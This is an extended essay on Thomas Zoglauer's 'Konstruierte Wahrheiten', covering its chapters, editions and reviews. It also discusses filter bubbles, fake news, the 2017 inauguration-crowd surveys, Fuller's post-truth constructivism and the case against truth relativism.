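# Thomas Zoglauer's "Konstruierte Wahrheiten": truth and knowledge in a post-factual age

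## The book, its author and its reception

*Konstruierte Wahrheiten: Wahrheit und Wissen im postfaktischen Zeitalter* (2021), in English "Constructed Truths: Truth and Knowledge in a Post-Factual Age", is a book by the German philosopher Thomas Zoglauer. A public debate is post-factual when the truth of a claim no longer decides whether people accept it. Zoglauer starts with fake news (roughly, false or misleading claims presented as news) and the social media on which it spreads. Most of the book, though, is about epistemology, the study of what knowledge is and how people acquire it.

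Zoglauer, born in 1960 in Remseck-Neckarrems in southern Germany, studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at the University of Stuttgart. He wrote his doctoral dissertation (1991) on theoretical terms, the words in a scientific theory for things nobody observes directly, such as "electron". His habilitation (1997), the second thesis that traditionally qualifies German academics for a professorship, dealt with conflicts between norms. According to frommann-holzboog's author page *Thomas Zoglauer*, he has worked at the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus since 1993 and lectured there in philosophy since 1998. He writes on the philosophy of science and technology and on applied ethics. Media studies is not among his listed research areas, which may help explain why the book moves on from the news so soon.

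Springer, the publisher, summarises Zoglauer's argument in its announcement of the English edition, *Constructed Truths* (2023). The more fake news circulates, the harder it becomes to tell truth from lies and knowledge from opinion, and this turns a political problem into a philosophical one. The philosophical questions are what truth is, how anyone can recognise it, and whether objective facts exist or everything is socially constructed. Social constructivism is the view that social processes produce knowledge or, in stronger versions, the facts themselves. According to the publisher's summary, Zoglauer blames post-factual thinking for the present crisis of truth and sees a way out of truth relativism, the view that a claim is true or false only relative to a person, group, culture or framework. Despite the book's title, he argues against constructivism, at least in its relativist form.

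The thesis has two parts, and a reader could accept one without the other. The first is the philosophical claim that relativism is avoidable, which has to be settled by argument. The second is the historical claim that post-factual thinking caused the recent crisis of truth, and it risks being empty. If a crisis of truth is a state in which people stop caring whether claims are true, then "post-factual thinking" is only another name for the crisis. The claim gains content if the term means something people could hold before the crisis and independently of it, such as a philosophical doctrine about truth.

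### The four chapters

The first chapter, *Phänomenologie des Postfaktischen* (2021), "Phenomenology of the Post-Factual", describes what post-factual debate looks like and how it arose. The computer scientist Gunnar Wolf gives the fullest account of the contents in *Constructed truths* (2024), his review of the English edition. In Wolf's summary, Zoglauer begins with the early internet, where people could reach each other without an editor in between, and moves on to the algorithms that later selected what each user saw. He then discusses echo chambers (groups whose members mostly hear their own views repeated and distrust outside sources), conspiracy theories and the denial of science. Towards the end, the chapter turns from history to philosophical questions, such as whether truth depends on the observer.

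Zoglauer appears to discuss constructivism and the objectivity of knowledge in the second chapter, *Epistemologie des Postfaktischen* (2021), or "Epistemology of the Post-Factual". Wolf places both topics in the middle of the book. Wolf explains constructivism as a question about whether an individual can build up knowledge from personal experience, which is closer to a theory of learning than to the issue here. The publisher's question is whether facts are *socially* constructed. This concerns what groups do, and a group can construct a "fact" that no member has experienced.

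*Wahrheitstheorien* ("Theories of Truth") comes third. A theory of truth in this sense explains what makes a claim true, rather than how to find out whether it is. Wolf mentions one, the correspondence theory, on which a claim is true if it agrees with how things are.

The last chapter, *Information und Wissen* ("Information and Knowledge"), is mainly about second-hand knowledge, which a person accepts on the word of others, such as experts, the press or a database. Wolf illustrates the problem by asking whether someone with no medical training who looks up symptoms in medical databases, honestly and carefully, can diagnose the illness and choose the treatment. Even if the information is correct, it is doubtful whether the person *knows* what a doctor knows. A book about fake news needs such a chapter because nearly everything people believe about politics or climate reaches them second-hand,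 and they could not learn whom to trust from a correct theory of truth.

Booksellers also advertise the book under six headings, as they do its English edition, *Constructed Truths* (2023). The first three are filter bubbles and echo chambers, conspiracy theories, and fake news. (A filter bubble is the narrow selection of information users see when algorithms show them what matches their past behaviour.) These three all seem to belong to chapter one, while the last three match chapters two to four. Because half of the headings cover a quarter of the chapters, a buyer could easily expect a book about the media.

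### The word "postfaktisch" and the setting of the book

The German adjective *postfaktisch* translates the English "post-truth", which the playwright Steve Tesich used in roughly its present sense in a 1992 essay for *The Nation*. Few Germans had come across the word before 2016. That September, after her party's losses in the Berlin state election, Chancellor Angela Merkel said that people now talked of living in post-factual times, which she took to mean that voters no longer cared about facts and followed only their feelings. Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year in November. In December the Gesellschaft für deutsche Sprache, a German language society, chose *postfaktisch* as the German word of the year, at the top of a list of ten that also included "Brexit" and "Trump-Effekt".

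"Post-truth" and "postfaktisch" are not exact equivalents. The English word refers to truth and the German one to facts, and philosophers have long disagreed about how the two are related. The prefix "post" is awkward in both words because it implies that facts once ruled public debate. Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science and one of Zoglauer's chief opponents, embraces the label and holds that the post-truth age began long ago, which would mean that neither Donald Trump nor social media started it.

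In *Mehr Öffentlichkeit wagen!* (roughly, "Let's dare more public debate"), the philosopher Romy Jaster describes the reaction to the Brexit campaign and Trump's first run for president. Writers in the arts pages of German newspapers announced a post-factual age and almost immediately blamed the postmodernists for it. The postmodernists had supposedly taught that there is no such thing as "the" truth and that what counts as true depends on power relations and language. Zoglauer also blamed a way of thinking for the crisis, which puts him recognisably on the accusers' side of a quarrel that was already under way.

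Most of the book's examples come from Donald Trump's first presidency and the COVID-19 pandemic. Wolf reports that Trump appears explicitly and repeatedly, as a politician who took advantage of the distortions of post-factual debate. That presidency ran from January 2017 to January 2021, so Zoglauer could look back on nearly all of it. In 2020 the pandemic pushed people into isolation and online communication while false claims about the virus multiplied. Wolf thinks the events of that year clearly prompted the book. This guess about Zoglauer's motive fits the publication date well enough, although by then the German debate about the post-factual was four years old and Zoglauer had been interested for thirty years in what scientific terms refer to.

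### Editions

Springer Vieweg, an imprint that mostly sells books on engineering and computing, published the first German edition of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten* in 2021. The English translation followed on 9 February 2023, with 149 pages of main text. Springer Gabler, a sister imprint, published a second German edition of 232 pages on 14 June 2025.

That is some 70 pages more than the English edition even with its front matter counted, though the comparison is rough, because German usually takes more space than English and page layouts differ. Springer announced no new topic for the second edition. Its advertising repeats the six headings, the question and the thesis it had used for the English translation two years earlier. Any additions therefore probably extend the existing chapters.

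Zoglauer's publisher, Springer, produced the English text with the machine translation service DeepL, and a person then revised it, mainly for content and not for style. Springer warns buyers that the result reads differently from a conventional translation. In a philosophical book the risk lies in the technical terms, which already vary in the advertising. The "post-factual age" of the German subtitle became a "Post-truth World", while the blurb below it uses "post-factual thinking", and the second chapter is called "Post-truth epistemology" in one list of contents and "Epistemology of the post-factual" in another. An English reader might look for a distinction between the two adjectives, but both translate the German *postfaktisch*. For arguments that depend on the exact wording of a definition, the German text is safer.

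### Reviews

Both known reviews appeared in March 2024 in *Computing Reviews*, a journal in which computing specialists review publications for their colleagues. The journal is an unusual place to review a book about theories of truth, but Springer had classed the English edition under "Computers and Society" and sold the electronic version in its computer science package, which probably determined who received a copy. As a result, neither review tests Zoglauer's arguments against the philosophical literature.

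Wolf liked the book, which he called "not a heavy read", and found its style easy to follow even on deep topics. He recommended it to people who want to understand epistemology through its modern expressions. It was "completely different" from what he had expected, because the publisher's description had led him to look for a study of how information flows through modern society and how this affected the politics of the early 2020s. He found the book far more abstract, with its main question being whether truth exists objectively or is a social construct. He did not count this as a fault, but he doubted that computing practitioners or academics were its main readership.

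The other reviewer, Anthony J. Duben (2024), was more enthusiastic in *Computing Reviews*. He argued that people outside philosophy and the social sciences should read the book because post-factual thinking has spread beyond academic philosophy "like a virus escaping from a laboratory". He added that the book would be worth reading even as "the only philosophy book you read this decade". These lines come from the bookseller's advertising, which is a reason to discount them a little. The same advertising quotes Wolf's praise but leaves out his surprise at the contents.

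The two reviewers drew different causal accounts from the book. In Wolf's, algorithms sort users into like-minded groups, the groups produce conspiracy theories and fake news, and fake news leads to a state in which nobody can tell truth from falsehood. In Duben's, the trouble starts with academic ideas that spread beyond the university. Zoglauer may well hold both views, and both could be true, but they require different evidence. Duben's account needs to explain how an academic doctrine reached people who have never opened a philosophy journal, and the virus comparison does not do so. His account also fits the publisher's summary better, since the summary attributes the problem to a way of thinking rather than to technology.

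No German review of the book itself seems to have appeared. The book also drew little attention online. Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research, counted 11 X users who had shared the first edition, one of them a scientist.

### The companion volume

Zoglauer also edited a collection, *Truth and Fake in the Post-Factual Digital Age*, with Peter Klimczak, a media scholar at the same university. It came out in German in 2021 and in English in 2023, the same years as *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*, and people easily confuse the two. According to the university's announcement, which has the same title as the collection, software should detect fakes faster and stop them from spreading, but it can only do so if somebody has first worked out how fakes differ from facts and how both differ from fiction. The collection therefore includes work by scholars from both the humanities and information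 technology.

It has eight chapters. The philosopher Axel Gelfert asks whether scientific hoaxes, such as nonsense papers submitted to expose a journal's standards, can be a legitimate tool of inquiry. Klimczak uses set theory to try to separate fact, fiction and fake, and Andreas Neumann examines how East Germany presented the Berlin Wall as protection against fascism. The last three chapters describe software. One program warns of possible fake news, TrustyTweet helps social media users judge what they read, and NewsDeps shows where news articles got their information.

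The volume opens with Zoglauer's "Truth Relativism, Science Skepticism and the Political Consequences", a chapter of about 25 pages whose first section has the same heading as the first chapter of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*. He uses Fuller as his example of how relativism and distrust of science help bring about a post-factual society and may threaten democracy. He ends with perspectival realism, the view that there is one reality independent of us, which we know only from limited points of view. Judging by the headings, the chapter is a short version of the book's central argument. None of its ten sections corresponds to the book's last chapter, on information and second-hand knowledge.

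In 2024 the journal *MEDIENwissenschaft* published Klaus Wiegerling's *Peter Klimczak, Thomas Zoglauer*, a two-page German review of this collection, not of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten*. Its keywords include hoaxes, Gelfert's subject, along with post-factual politics, truth relativism and the correspondence theory. Post-factual politics and truth relativism are also section headings in Zoglauer's chapter, so the review is probably the closest there is to a German response to his argument.

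## Fake news, echo chambers and what makes a debate post-factual

The first chapter of *Konstruierte Wahrheiten* explains post-factual debate as the end of a causal chain. In Wolf's summary, an internet without editors briefly looks like a utopia of free information. Then "algorithmic gatekeepers" take over the editors' job, picking news that resembles what the user has already shown interest in. Users drift into communities, each with its own account of events. Conspiracy theories spread there, followed by pseudoscience and the denial of science, which peaked during the pandemic. Eventually readers decide by purely subjective criteria whether global warming is real or propaganda. Nobody can tell true from false any more, claims have only a rhetorical function, and rational debate becomes impossible.

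Newspaper editors also selected the news, so selection alone cannot be the problem. But a newspaper gave all its readers the same selection, so neighbours who disagreed about the front page were still discussing the same stories. Personalised feeds remove some of that common ground, and the early part of the chain depends on how much they remove.

The later stages can also happen without the early ones. Tobacco companies disputed the harm of smoking, and lobby groups were denying climate change in the 1990s, long before personalised feeds existed. So the chain can at most explain why the later stages became more common or more influential.

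I find the last step the hardest to accept as it stands, because it combines confusion about the truth with indifference to it. Confusion does not obviously lead to indifference. A patient with three contradictory diagnoses cannot tell which is true but cares very much. People can also be indifferent without ever having been confused. A spokesman who repeats a claim for effect, for example, may know that it is false.

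### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011. Users in a filter bubble often do not notice what the algorithm has left out. Members of an echo chamber may know the outside view well, but they distrust anyone who holds it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew this distinction in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), using "epistemic bubble" for any structure that leaves out relevant voices, whether or not an algorithm built it.

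Nguyen's test for telling a bubble from an echo chamber is to show people the information they are missing. People who were only in a bubble can take it in and change their minds. Members of an echo chamber will treat it as another lie from a source they already distrust, and their distrust may even grow.

This leaves a gap in Zoglauer's chain. An algorithm can keep an article from a user, but hiding the article does not convince the user that its author is a liar. Someone has to encourage that belief, and politicians who denounce the press are obvious candidates. If so, leaders and members are at least as responsible as the software for the stubbornness of the separate communities.

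Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu, Yasemin Savas and colleagues tested the algorithm's role directly in *Short-term Exposure to Filter-bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025). They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Some people got balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones, so the researchers could separate what the system offered from what users would have chosen anyway. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's opinions about policy. This weakens the argument that personalised selection leads people to form separate pictures of the world, though only for short exposure, because experiments of this kind can't reproduce years of use.

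Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and colleagues got a different result in a longer experiment on a real platform, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm also showed users fewer posts from traditional news media, which is good evidence for the first links of the chain, in which editors lose influence and software gains it. The study is weaker evidence for the filter bubble, because a feed that gave all users more of what they already liked should have driven left and right apart, and the researchers found no significant effect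 on hostility between the parties.

Whether researchers find echo chambers seems to depend a good deal on how they look for them. David Hartmann, Sonja Mei Wang, Lena Pohlmann and Bettina Berendt reviewed 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2025). Studies that used platform data to measure who connects with whom tended to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read and watch tended not to. Both results can be right, because someone may share posts only with political allies and still watch the evening news, hear a colleague disagree at lunch and read the other side's posts. Echo chambers therefore do exist on some platforms, but it is too strong to say that most of their members have "separate pictures of the world".

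### Conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of a powerful group. Some explanations that fit this definition are true, such as that of the Watergate affair. In the critical sense used here, supporters of a conspiracy theory also protect it from refutation by counting missing evidence as proof of a good cover-up and hostile experts as part of the plot. Science denial is different in principle, because someone can reject climate research out of wishful thinking without supposing that anyone is hiding anything. In practice, people who reject the findings of nearly a whole profession need to explain why it is wrong, and a conspiracy is the easiest explanation to find.

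Conspiracy theories fit well into an echo chamber because they give its members a reason to distrust outsiders. However, belief in them has not markedly increased in the United States and Western Europe over recent decades, according to long-term surveys by Joseph Uscinski and colleagues, which the Bremen sociologist Nils Kumkar cites in *Die Wahrheitskrise als Krise gesellschaftlicher Selbstverständigung* (2023). In Germany, the Mainz long-term study of trust in the media recorded a fall in agreement with conspiracy statements between 2016 and 2020. Kumkar reports in *Alternative Fakten* (2022) that at the end of the first pandemic year, agreement was at its lowest since the surveys began and trust in the media was at its highest.

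The survey figures fit poorly with the claim that science denial peaked during the pandemic, though they do not settle the question. They stop before the fights over vaccination in 2021, and a national average can stay flat while a small group becomes much more extreme. Still, if the chain describes what happened to the public as a whole, the surveys should show a rise, and they do not.

### What counts as fake news

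In *What is Fake News?* (2018), the philosophers Romy Jaster and David Lanius define fake news as news that lacks both truth and truthfulness. News lacks truth if it is false or misleading, and it lacks truthfulness if whoever spreads it intends to deceive or does not care whether it is true.

Both conditions are needed to distinguish fake news from similar cases. A reporter who gets a figure wrong in good faith has made an error, because the figure is false but the reporter is being truthful. Satire also contains false statements, but the satirist expects the audience to recognise them as false. Lies and fake news overlap but are not the same. A husband who lies about where he spent the evening is not publishing news, and a website owner who invents stories for advertising money need not be lying in the strict sense, because he may not know whether a given story happens to be true.

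According to Wolf's summary of Zoglauer, fake news appears when readers judge scientific theories by subjective criteria or question what most traditional outlets present as fact. This describes what readers do, whereas Jaster and Lanius describe the item and the person who spreads it. As a definition it would be too broad, because a reader who rejects an accurate report out of prejudice has not turned it into fake news. It would also cover justified doubt, since traditional outlets are sometimes wrong. Zoglauer's own wording may well be more careful than Wolf's summary. The description works better as an account of post-factual reception, which can occur even where every report is correct.

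Nicola Gess's *Halbwahrheiten* (2021) starts from Hannah Arendt's view that facts give political opinion its subject matter and keep speculation within limits. Half-truths appear to respect the facts but free speculation from those limits. Gess contrasts them with lies, which remain tied to the truth, if only by contradicting it, whereas half-truths lead into a post-factual world of narratives.

Donald Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, provided an example in January 2017, when he argued that Trump's inauguration had drawn a record crowd. Spicer told reporters that 420,000 people had used the Washington metro that day, compared with 317,000 at Barack Obama's previous inauguration. The 317,000 figure was genuine, but it counted only trips up to 11 a.m. The full-day totals were about 571,000 for Trump's inauguration and 782,000 for Obama's.

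Jaster and Lanius can easily account for the content, because "misleading" covers a true number in a false comparison. Truthfulness is harder to judge. According to FactCheck.org's *The Facts on Crowd Size* (2017), Spicer later admitted that some of his figures were wrong but said he had believed them at the time. If he had taken reasonable care, this was an error, but if he had used whatever numbers suited him, he met the condition of indifference, and any outlet that knowingly ran his comparison as news would have been spreading fake news. Whether the same sentence counts as fake news therefore depends on the speaker's state of mind, which outsiders can rarely check. When thousands of people then repeat it sincerely, does the first speaker's attitude count, or that of each person who passes it on?

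On the reader-centred description, only the audience's reasons for accepting or rejecting Spicer's comparison matter, so his state of mind and the fault in the comparison are both irrelevant. Gess's account draws attention to a practical problem that the other two descriptions leave out. A fact-checker who looks up 317,000 will find that the number is correct, and has to challenge the story around it instead.

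### Kumkar's rival diagnosis

Kumkar thinks that focusing on people who believe false things, as the argument has so far, is mostly a mistake. In *Alternative Fakten*, he argues that people use "alternative facts" to escape situations in which the facts are already clear but pose a dilemma they cannot or do not want to face. His publisher compares alternative facts to smoke grenades. They make it harder to act on reality, without building a second one. Jens Maeße (2023) notes in his review of the book that the approach draws on systems theory, a kind of sociology that studies what a statement does in communication and leaves aside what the speaker is thinking.

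The best evidence comes from a discussion of pandemic measures on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right German party. As Kumkar describes it, some participants said that COVID-19 was the yearly flu, others that it was a cold, others that it was too infectious for masks to work, and others that it might not exist at all. Although these claims cannot all be true, the participants expressly agreed with each other because they all rejected the official version.

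Kumkar found the same pattern in a 2009 report by the NIPCC, an organisation of climate change deniers. Its summary states that nobody can reliably predict warming, that the climate is not changing, that solar wind is responsible, that carbon dioxide could not have such an effect, and that a warmer world would be desirable anyway. These claims do not form a coherent theory of the climate, but they work well enough to delay climate policy. They also put fact-checkers in a difficult position, because rebutting them gives the impression that the matter is still open to dispute.

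On this account, an alternative fact can have an effect even if few people believe it, as long as others assume that many voters do. Trump encouraged this assumption with his stock phrase about what lots of people were saying. Kumkar cites a 2021 survey in which 82 per cent of respondents feared that political disinformation was endangering democracy. He sees a second-order crisis, in which talk about uncertainty has grown while uncertainty itself may not have. Social media contributed to this talk by giving journalists and researchers a huge archive of everyday conversation in which they could always find more falsehoods.

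Kumkar's and Zoglauer's views are closer than they seem. In Wolf's summary, Zoglauer's chain also ends with claims that serve only a rhetorical function. In that chain, people first lose the ability to tell true from false. Kumkar thinks people can reach the same point without this loss, because everyone involved may have a fairly good idea of the facts.

I don't think the Facebook evidence fully supports Kumkar on this. People who contradict each other about the virus can still sincerely believe that the government is lying. He has shown that they share no rival picture of the world, which counts against talk of parallel realities but doesn't rule out false beliefs. A group whose members agree only that outsiders are deceiving them is still an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition.

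Kumkar also points out that tens of millions of Americans told pollsters that the 2020 election had been stolen, but fewer than 10,000 took to the streets in January 2021. He is right to concede that inaction does not prove disbelief, since plenty of people sincerely expect a climate catastrophe and still fly on holiday.

### The inauguration crowd

Trump took office on 20 January 2017. The next day, at CIA headquarters, he complained that a television network had shown an empty field at his inauguration, and said the crowd had looked to him like a million and a half people. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, then told the press that it had been "the largest audience to ever witness an inauguration, period", but photographs showed otherwise. On 22 January the NBC interviewer Chuck Todd pressed Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway about Spicer's claims, and she described them as "alternative facts",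 as Graves and Qiu (2017) record in *Kellyanne Conway's back and forth with Chuck Todd on 'alternative facts,' annotated*.

On the parallel-reality reading, the White House was offering its supporters a different world to believe in, and their distrust of the press would lead them to accept it. In his chapter of Klimczak and Zoglauer's collection, Christer Petersen takes the phrase seriously in roughly this sense and asks which theory of reality lies behind it. In his own chapter, Zoglauer presents Trump as someone who knows how to pass off personal opinion as definite truth. He too treats such statements as claims that people are meant to accept, however much academic relativism may have contributed to their success.

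Kumkar's reading starts from an embarrassment for Trump, who presented himself as a president carried by a mass movement but had lost the popular vote and now had a small crowd as well. In Kumkar's analysis, Conway didn't need to establish a rival number because she made Todd look like an ideologue who forced a clear answer onto a question that nobody could settle. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute, noted at the time that she had turned an exchange about facts into one about tone by complaining that Todd had laughed at her. Conway later compared the matter to a glass that is half full or half empty, which fits a tactic better than a sincere belief, since people seldom give up their picture of the world so casually.

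But the speakers' behaviour cannot show what their audience believed. Finding that out requires asking the audience questions that separate belief from loyalty. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks did this within days in a survey of nearly 1,400 American adults, published as *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (2018). They showed everyone two photographs, one of Obama's inauguration crowd in 2009 and one of Trump's, without saying which was which. They asked half of the respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half only which showed more people.

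The second question can be answered by looking at the pictures, without any knowledge of politics, yet 15 per cent of Trump voters picked the emptier one, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters. This is hard to explain as a false belief. The Trump voters who chose it had probably recognised the photographs and were expressing support for their side, as one would expect from Kumkar's account.

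The other half of the experiment gives him less support. Asked which photograph showed Trump's inauguration, 41 per cent of Trump voters chose wrongly, against 21 per cent of non-voters and 8 per cent of Clinton voters. Some of these Trump voters were surely just showing loyalty too. But a person who sincerely believed Spicer would give the same answer, assuming that the fuller picture had to be Trump's. Paying respondents for each correct answer might separate the two groups, because those who were only showing loyalty would have a reason to stop, while sincere believers would still choose the fuller photograph.

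## The case against truth relativism and constructivism

The survey on the inauguration photographs makes sense only if one crowd really was larger than the other, whatever Trump or Clinton voters preferred to see. Truth relativists deny that even a claim like this can be true for everyone. Others who call truth "constructed" mean something so mild that hardly any philosopher would object. A case against constructivism therefore has to begin by defining the word.

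### Four meanings of "constructed"

Egyptologists believe that Pharaoh Ramses II died of tuberculosis. The French sociologist Bruno Latour objected that he could not have, because nobody discovered the bacillus until the 1880s, some three thousand years later. According to The Philosophical Salon's *Who's Afraid of the Postfactual?*, this is the favourite example of constructivism's critics. Someone who calls the truth about Ramses's death constructed could mean any of four things:

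- We make our concepts. Modern doctors developed the concept of tuberculosis, and the pharaoh's physicians had no equivalent.
- What counts as justified varies between groups. A court physician who blamed a demon may have reasoned well by the standards of his profession.
- Truth itself varies. "Ramses died of tuberculosis" is true for modern pathologists and false for his court. This is truth relativism.
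- The facts themselves vary. There was no bacillus in the pharaoh's world, though there is one in ours. This is ontological relativism.

Zoglauer rejects both truth relativism and ontological relativism, which he criticises in a separate section of the companion chapter. He can accept that we make our concepts and that standards of justification vary. His own perspectival realism even gives reason to expect this, since people with different points of view will describe things differently and have different evidence. But he cannot accept that all standards of justification are equally good, a view the philosopher Paul Boghossian calls "equal validity". On that view, the demon would be as good an explanation as the bacillus.

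Truth relativism and ontological relativism are easy to confuse. On the correspondence theory, each implies the other, because a claim is true if it agrees with how things are, so its truth can vary only if things vary. A relativist can separate the two by rejecting that theory and defining truth as, for example, whatever a group's best methods support. Ramses would then still have a single cause of death, but calling a claim about it "true" would no longer mean that the claim states the actual cause.

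Some facts do depend on a group. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, as the philosopher John Searle pointed out. Yet a foreign visitor who insists that the note is worthless paper is mistaken. The publisher therefore poses a false choice between objective facts and social construction, at least for money, borders and presidents.

### Fuller's defence of the post-factual

Steve Fuller, Zoglauer's main target in the companion chapter, holds a chair in social epistemology (the study of how groups and institutions produce knowledge) at the University of Warwick. His argument in *Post-Truth: Knowledge as a Power Game* (2018) grew out of the symmetry principle, which the sociologist David Bloor introduced in 1976. The principle requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. If they explain a failed theory by its supporters' training, interests and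 alliances, they should look for the same causes behind a successful one and not explain its success by its truth. As a method this is fairly harmless, since a historian can set truth aside while studying a dispute without denying that one side was right.

Fuller goes much further and sees science as a game on two levels. People compete under the rules and also over the rules themselves, such as what counts as evidence and who may take part. In his view, whoever controls the rules decides what is accepted as true. People who appeal to "the truth" are usually those the current rules favour. A debate becomes post-factual when the others openly contest those rules.

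On this view, experts are players like everyone else, with no special claim to be believed. Fuller likens universities and professional bodies to a protection racket, because people need a degree to be taken seriously. He thinks a better educated public with access to social media no longer has to put up with this. William Lynch (2022) reports in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice?* that Fuller compares the change to the Protestant Reformation, which gave believers access to God without going through the Catholic Church. Fuller therefore regards the ugly side of post-factual debate as "growth pains of a maturing democratic intelligence", a phrase quoted in *A Different Perspective on Post-Truth*, a sympathetic review of his book.

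Zoglauer puts the position more bluntly in the abstract of his chapter in Klimczak and Zoglauer's collection, where he writes that Fuller sees science as a game in which "power decides what is true and what is false". The whole dispute is about the difference between this claim and the milder one that power decides what *passes for* true. The milder claim is a sociological one and is often correct.

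### The realist's replies

The abstract gives Zoglauer's verdict on Fuller, and his replies to Fuller must be consistent with perspectival realism. A realist can begin with cases in which those in power backed a false theory. In 1948 the Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and geneticists lost their posts. Lysenko had won Fuller's game on both levels, but his victory did not change how wheat inherits its traits. Fuller could answer that the geneticists merely won a later round, and politics did contribute, since Lysenko lost his protector when Khrushchev fell in 1964. But politics in Moscow does not explain why breeders in other countries had been getting results from genetics all along.

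Much of Fuller's complaint about expertise is compatible with realism. Professions do restrict entry, sometimes for their own benefit. But astronomers deserve trust about the next eclipse because they have predicted past ones correctly, and an amateur with the same record would deserve the same trust. Fuller's suspicion has more force where experts rarely face a clear test, as with long-range economic forecasts.

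Scepticism about a particular finding normally relies on other findings. Someone who distrusts a drug trial because it had only twenty patients is trusting statistics. Scepticism about science as a whole can't rely on other findings in this way, so Fuller appeals to cases in history where defeated views came back. The physicist Ernst Mach criticised Newton's mechanics, Max Planck attacked him for it, and Mach's criticism later helped to inspire Einstein. This is a good reason to preserve minority views. But if the Newtonians were wrong while they controlled physics, their control did not make them right, which undermines the idea that power determines what is true.

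Boghossian has two arguments against ontological relativism that apply directly to Ramses. First, bacilli were destroying lungs long before anyone described them, and scientists in the 1880s could not cause something that had already happened. Second, if one community could construct the fact that the bacillus was in the pharaoh's lungs, and another the fact that it was not, both would be facts, which is impossible. An ontological relativist may reply that each fact holds only in its own community's world. But then the pathologist and the court physician are talking about two different bodies, so they do not disagree, and it becomes hard to say why either should listen to the other.

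The Philosophical Salon considers Boghossian's version of Latour a caricature, and regards a belief in bare facts as no better founded than its opposite. Latour's remark can be read more mildly to mean that nobody in ancient Egypt could have *diagnosed* tuberculosis, because the diagnosis requires laboratories and concepts that did not exist then. Zoglauer could agree with that, but it gives no reason to deny that Ramses had the disease.

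### Does relativism refute itself?

The oldest objection to relativism goes back to Plato, who directed it at Protagoras and his saying that man is the measure of all things. In a modern form, it takes the statement "all truth is relative" and applies it to itself:

1. "All truth is relative" is itself a claim. If it is true, it is true either for everyone or only for some.
2. If it is true for everyone, then one claim is true for everyone, which is just what the relativist denies. The statement is therefore false.
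3. If it is true only for some, it may be false for others, such as people who believe in absolute truth.
4. The relativist has then given those people no reason to change their minds.
5. So "all truth is relative" is either false or of no concern to anyone who does not already accept it.

Step 2 is sound and shows a real contradiction. Plato tried to derive a contradiction from the other branch as well. Protagoras has to admit that his critics' beliefs are true, and they believe he is wrong, so he has to admit that he is wrong. But this argument leaves out the qualification "for them". Protagoras has to admit only that his doctrine is false for his critics, and it can still be true for him.

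The relativist's best answer is to accept that relativism is only relatively true and to deny step 4. People often persuade each other by starting from premises the other side already holds. A relativist can likewise try to show believers in absolute truth, by their own standards, that every search for neutral standards has failed, and she doesn't need an absolute truth of her own to do this.

Boghossian adds that "Relativism is true for relativists" is itself a claim. If it holds for everyone, it is an absolute truth, and relativism denies that there are any. If it does not, the relativist can say only that it is true for relativists that relativism is true for relativists, and so on without end. This regress is not contradictory, but it is doubtful whether anyone can believe, or even understand, a claim with endless qualifications.

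A relativist can also avoid self-refutation by limiting relativism to particular domains. *A Plurality of True Moralities?* treats moral relativism as a local relativism, which relies on one notion of truth to reject another. "There are no universal moral truths" is a claim about morality rather than a moral claim, so it can be true for everyone without refuting itself. Similarly, someone can consistently hold that all findings in physics and medicine are relative but that this philosophical thesis is not, though it would be strange to trust philosophy more than physics.

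The self-refutation argument therefore defeats anyone who claims that relativism about *all* truth is itself true for everyone. It cannot show that claims about crowds, viruses or the climate hold for everyone, and these are the claims that matter in post-factual debate. For them, the philosopher Lutz Wingert offers a more useful principle in *Anti-Relativismus ohne Dogmatismus*. He holds that whether a claim's truth conditions are met does not depend on who makes the claim. "Obama's crowd in 2009 was larger than Trump's in 2017" is true if more people stood there in 2009. Whether Obama, Trump or nobody asserts it has no bearing on its truth, though it greatly affects who believes it. Wingert also applies the principle to moral norms such as human rights, but one can be a realist about crowds without accepting that further step.

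### Fuller's later statement

In 2021 Fuller replied to an earlier critique by Lynch, his former student, and explained why he is not an ordinary relativist. Ordinary relativists, he says, imagine closed communities, each with its own truth. Fuller calls his own view constructivism. He thinks that people belong to many groups at once, and that any perspective could become the standard for judging all the others. In his view, no perspective stays privileged permanently, because it must eventually hold up against its rivals.

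If the people who control the rules also decide whether something has proved itself, they cannot fail the test. They can fail only if the result depends partly on something beyond their control, which is roughly what realists mean by reality.

Fuller's examples also fit realism better than he seems to notice. In one, which he borrows from the logician Gottlob Frege, early observers took the Morning Star and the Evening Star for two bodies, and astronomers later found that both were Venus. The observers had two limited perspectives on one planet, which is close to Zoglauer's perspectival realism. Fuller also lists paired terms for the same thing, in which my "expert consensus" is your "groupthink" and my "common sense" is your "filter bubble". But one can often find out which label fits. A consensus is groupthink if its members ignored contrary evidence, and outsiders can check whether they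 did.

Lynch traces the problem to the symmetry principle, a method for studying disputes among trained scientists that became a doctrine about society at large. In this way, "methodological relativism became ontological relativism". He adds that strict symmetry allows only two attitudes to experts. The sociologist Harry Collins concludes that outsiders have no grounds to contradict scientists who have reached agreement, while Fuller concludes that outsiders should challenge all of them. Neither attitude lets citizens distinguish a reliable expert from one serving an industry, which is what they usually need to do.

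### Does relativism harm democracy?

Zoglauer's warning about democracy is cautious. He says only that relativism and science scepticism "contribute" to a post-factual society. This could mean that politicians learned from the theorists, that the public became more willing to accept falsehoods, or that academics lost the confidence to contradict them.

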